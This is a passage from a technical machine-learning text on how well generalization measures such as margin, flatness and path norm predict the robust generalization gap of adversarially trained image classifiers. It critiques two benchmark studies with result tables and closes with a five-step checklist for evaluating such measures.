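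When PGD fails to find the strongest perturbations, it also distorts any measure computed from the attacked images. The PGD margin comes out too wide, and the PGD cross-entropy, KL divergence and local Lipschitz constant come out too low. If PGD fails mainly on training images, it inflates both the margin and the generalization gap, which can create a spurious correlation between them. The benign margin and benign input-gradient norm don't depend on the attack, but the gap they are compared with may still be wrong.

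*PRBench*, the benchmark of robustness to random and worst-case perturbations, includes a ResNet-18 trained on randomly perturbed CIFAR-10 images, with an emphasis on the perturbations that caused the highest losses. Its robust test accuracy was 41.8% under PGD10 and 33.5% under 20-step PGD, but 0% under AutoAttack. Its generalization gap under 20-step PGD was 1.1 points, so anyone relying on that attack would conclude that the network was moderately robust and generalized almost perfectly.

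### Random noise and worst-case attacks

*PRBench* covers 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures, including vision transformers with up to 307 million parameters. It shows how the gap varies with the training method, but it doesn't evaluate margin, smoothness or flatness. The table gives its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracies are percentages under 20-step PGD, and each training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and gap.

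| Training method | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test | Gap under attack (points) | Gap under random noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-PR | 74.0 | 46.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 |
| AT | 74.5 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 11.4 |
| MART | 71.2 | 53.8 | 17.4 | 6.8 |
| TRADES | 69.3 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| CLP | 68.7 | 53.3 | 15.3 | 8.1 |
| KL-PGD | 63.0 | 48.4 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| ALP | 62.5 | 54.1 | 8.4 | 5.3 |

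ALP and CLP penalize the squared difference between the outputs for benign and attacked images. ALP adds this penalty to the loss on attacked images, and CLP adds it to the loss on benign images. Like AT, KL-PGD trains on cross-entropy, but its attack maximizes the KL divergence. AT-PR runs several PGD attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of misclassified inputs.

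The rankings by gap and by robust training accuracy agree on 20 of the 21 pairs of methods (τ = 0.90). This supports the training-fit explanation on a separate set of models, although the table has only one network per method. Some of the agreement also follows from how the gap is calculated, because it is training accuracy minus test accuracy, and training accuracy varies more across these methods.

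*PRBench* instead proposes that penalizing changes in the output reduces the gap by making training smoother. ALP, CLP, TRADES and MART all have such a penalty, and all have smaller gaps than AT. But KL-PGD has no such penalty, and its gap is still 10.4 points smaller than AT's. It also fits the attacked training images much less closely than AT does.

The theoretical argument in *PRBench* has a similar weakness. Its upper bound on the gap grows with the quantity

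$$4\beta\varepsilon + 2L_w,$$

where $L_w$ limits how fast the network's output changes with its weights, and $\beta$ limits how fast the output's gradient with respect to the weights changes with the image. According to *PRBench*, training on random noise avoids this term and therefore generalizes better. But the term remains positive when $\varepsilon = 0$ and there is no attack at all, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the attack.

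Standard training and training on uniform random noise produced even smaller gaps, below 0.1 points under 20-step PGD, but only because the attack succeeded on nearly every training and test image.

*PRBench* defines accuracy under random noise using only the images that a network classifies correctly without noise, but the reported gaps probably also include images that the network misclassifies without noise. By that definition, AT's test accuracy under noise is 99.6%, so its gap can't exceed 0.4 points. The reported gap is 11.4 points. If the gaps do include the misclassified images, they mostly reflect ordinary generalization, and a measure that predicts them may reveal little about resistance to attacks.

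### Measures that move when accuracy doesn't

*Position*, the paper on the fragility of generalization measures, examines how much a measure changes when the network's performance doesn't. All of its experiments use standard training. In one experiment, a ResNet-50 learned to classify FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. With Adam as the optimizer and small training sets, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the network's path norm from about 0.1 to more than 100,000, while test error hardly changed.

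To compare measures, *Position* takes all pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point. For a measure with values $C_r$ and $C_s$ on two such networks, the spread is

$$\operatorname{median}\,\big|\ln C_r - \ln C_s\big|.$$

Raising $e$ to this power gives the typical ratio between the two values. The networks differ in learning rate, optimizer, stopping rule and random seed. The table gives ratios based on the median spread across two datasets and three architectures.

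| Measure | Typical ratio between equally accurate networks |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1.0 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness, noise scaled to each weight | 1.3 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness | 1.5 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | More than $10^{28}$ |

A second version of the score subtracts the spread between networks that differ only in their random seed. The remainder is large for most measures, so training settings cause much of the variation.

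The number of parameters is perfectly stable only because it can't change within an architecture, and it is useless for predicting the robust generalization gap (τ = −0.03 among the 1,344 networks). The score is also limited because squaring a measure doubles its spread without changing how it ranks networks. A ratio of 3 is serious if the measure varies by a factor of 5 between good and bad networks, but unimportant if it varies by a factor of a million.

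Besides stability, *Position* tests whether a measure levels off once the network classifies every training image correctly, and whether it is higher for harder datasets. One PAC-Bayes measure, based on the size of the weights, was less sensitive to training settings than the path norm but gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

The measure that did best overall estimates how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data. It reflected the difficulty of the dataset and the benefit of more training data. But it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it can't distinguish an overfitted network from an early-stopped one. The scores don't cover the input-gradient norm or the local Lipschitz constant, so we can't tell from them whether these smoothness measures are stable.

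Some of the tests would work on robust networks without modification. For certain networks with normalization layers, *Position* describes a training schedule that makes the weights grow without changing any prediction. An attacker faces the same classifier, so a reliable measure shouldn't change. Another test rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way. This doesn't make the task harder for a fully connected network. It also doesn't help or hinder the attacker, because the usual attack budget limits the change to each pixel separately.

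The other tests need adjusting for adversarial training. The equally accurate networks that were compared had usually been trained until they fitted their training set, so equal test error meant a nearly equal generalization gap. Adversarially trained networks with equal robust test error can have very different gaps, so a test of gap prediction should pair networks with equal gaps instead. A measure that stops changing late in adversarial training may also fail to reflect robust overfitting.

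### How to check a claimed measure

A researcher who claims that a measure predicts robust generalization can check the claim in five steps.

1. **Declare the target.** Decide in advance whether the measure should predict the gap in robust error, the gap in robust loss, or robust test accuracy, and whether higher values should mean better or worse results.
2. **Leave out non-robust models.** The limit of 1.5 on PGD cross-entropy is one option for CIFAR-10. The remaining models should cover several architectures and training methods, with a record of which checkpoint each one uses.
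3. **Control for training fit.** Compare models with similar robust training error, and check whether the measure predicts the target better than robust training error does on its own.
4. **Use a strong attack.** AutoAttack on 1,000 training and 1,000 test images takes a thirtieth of the time needed for all of CIFAR-10. For a study of 1,300 networks, that reduces the estimate of at least a year to at least 12 days, at the cost of a sampling error of about two points in each gap. Measures based on attacked images should also hardly change when PGD takes more steps or starts from more random points.
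5. **Repeat the training with different seeds.** For a measure that varies as much between runs as worst-case flatness, one network per training method isn't enough to show that two methods differ.
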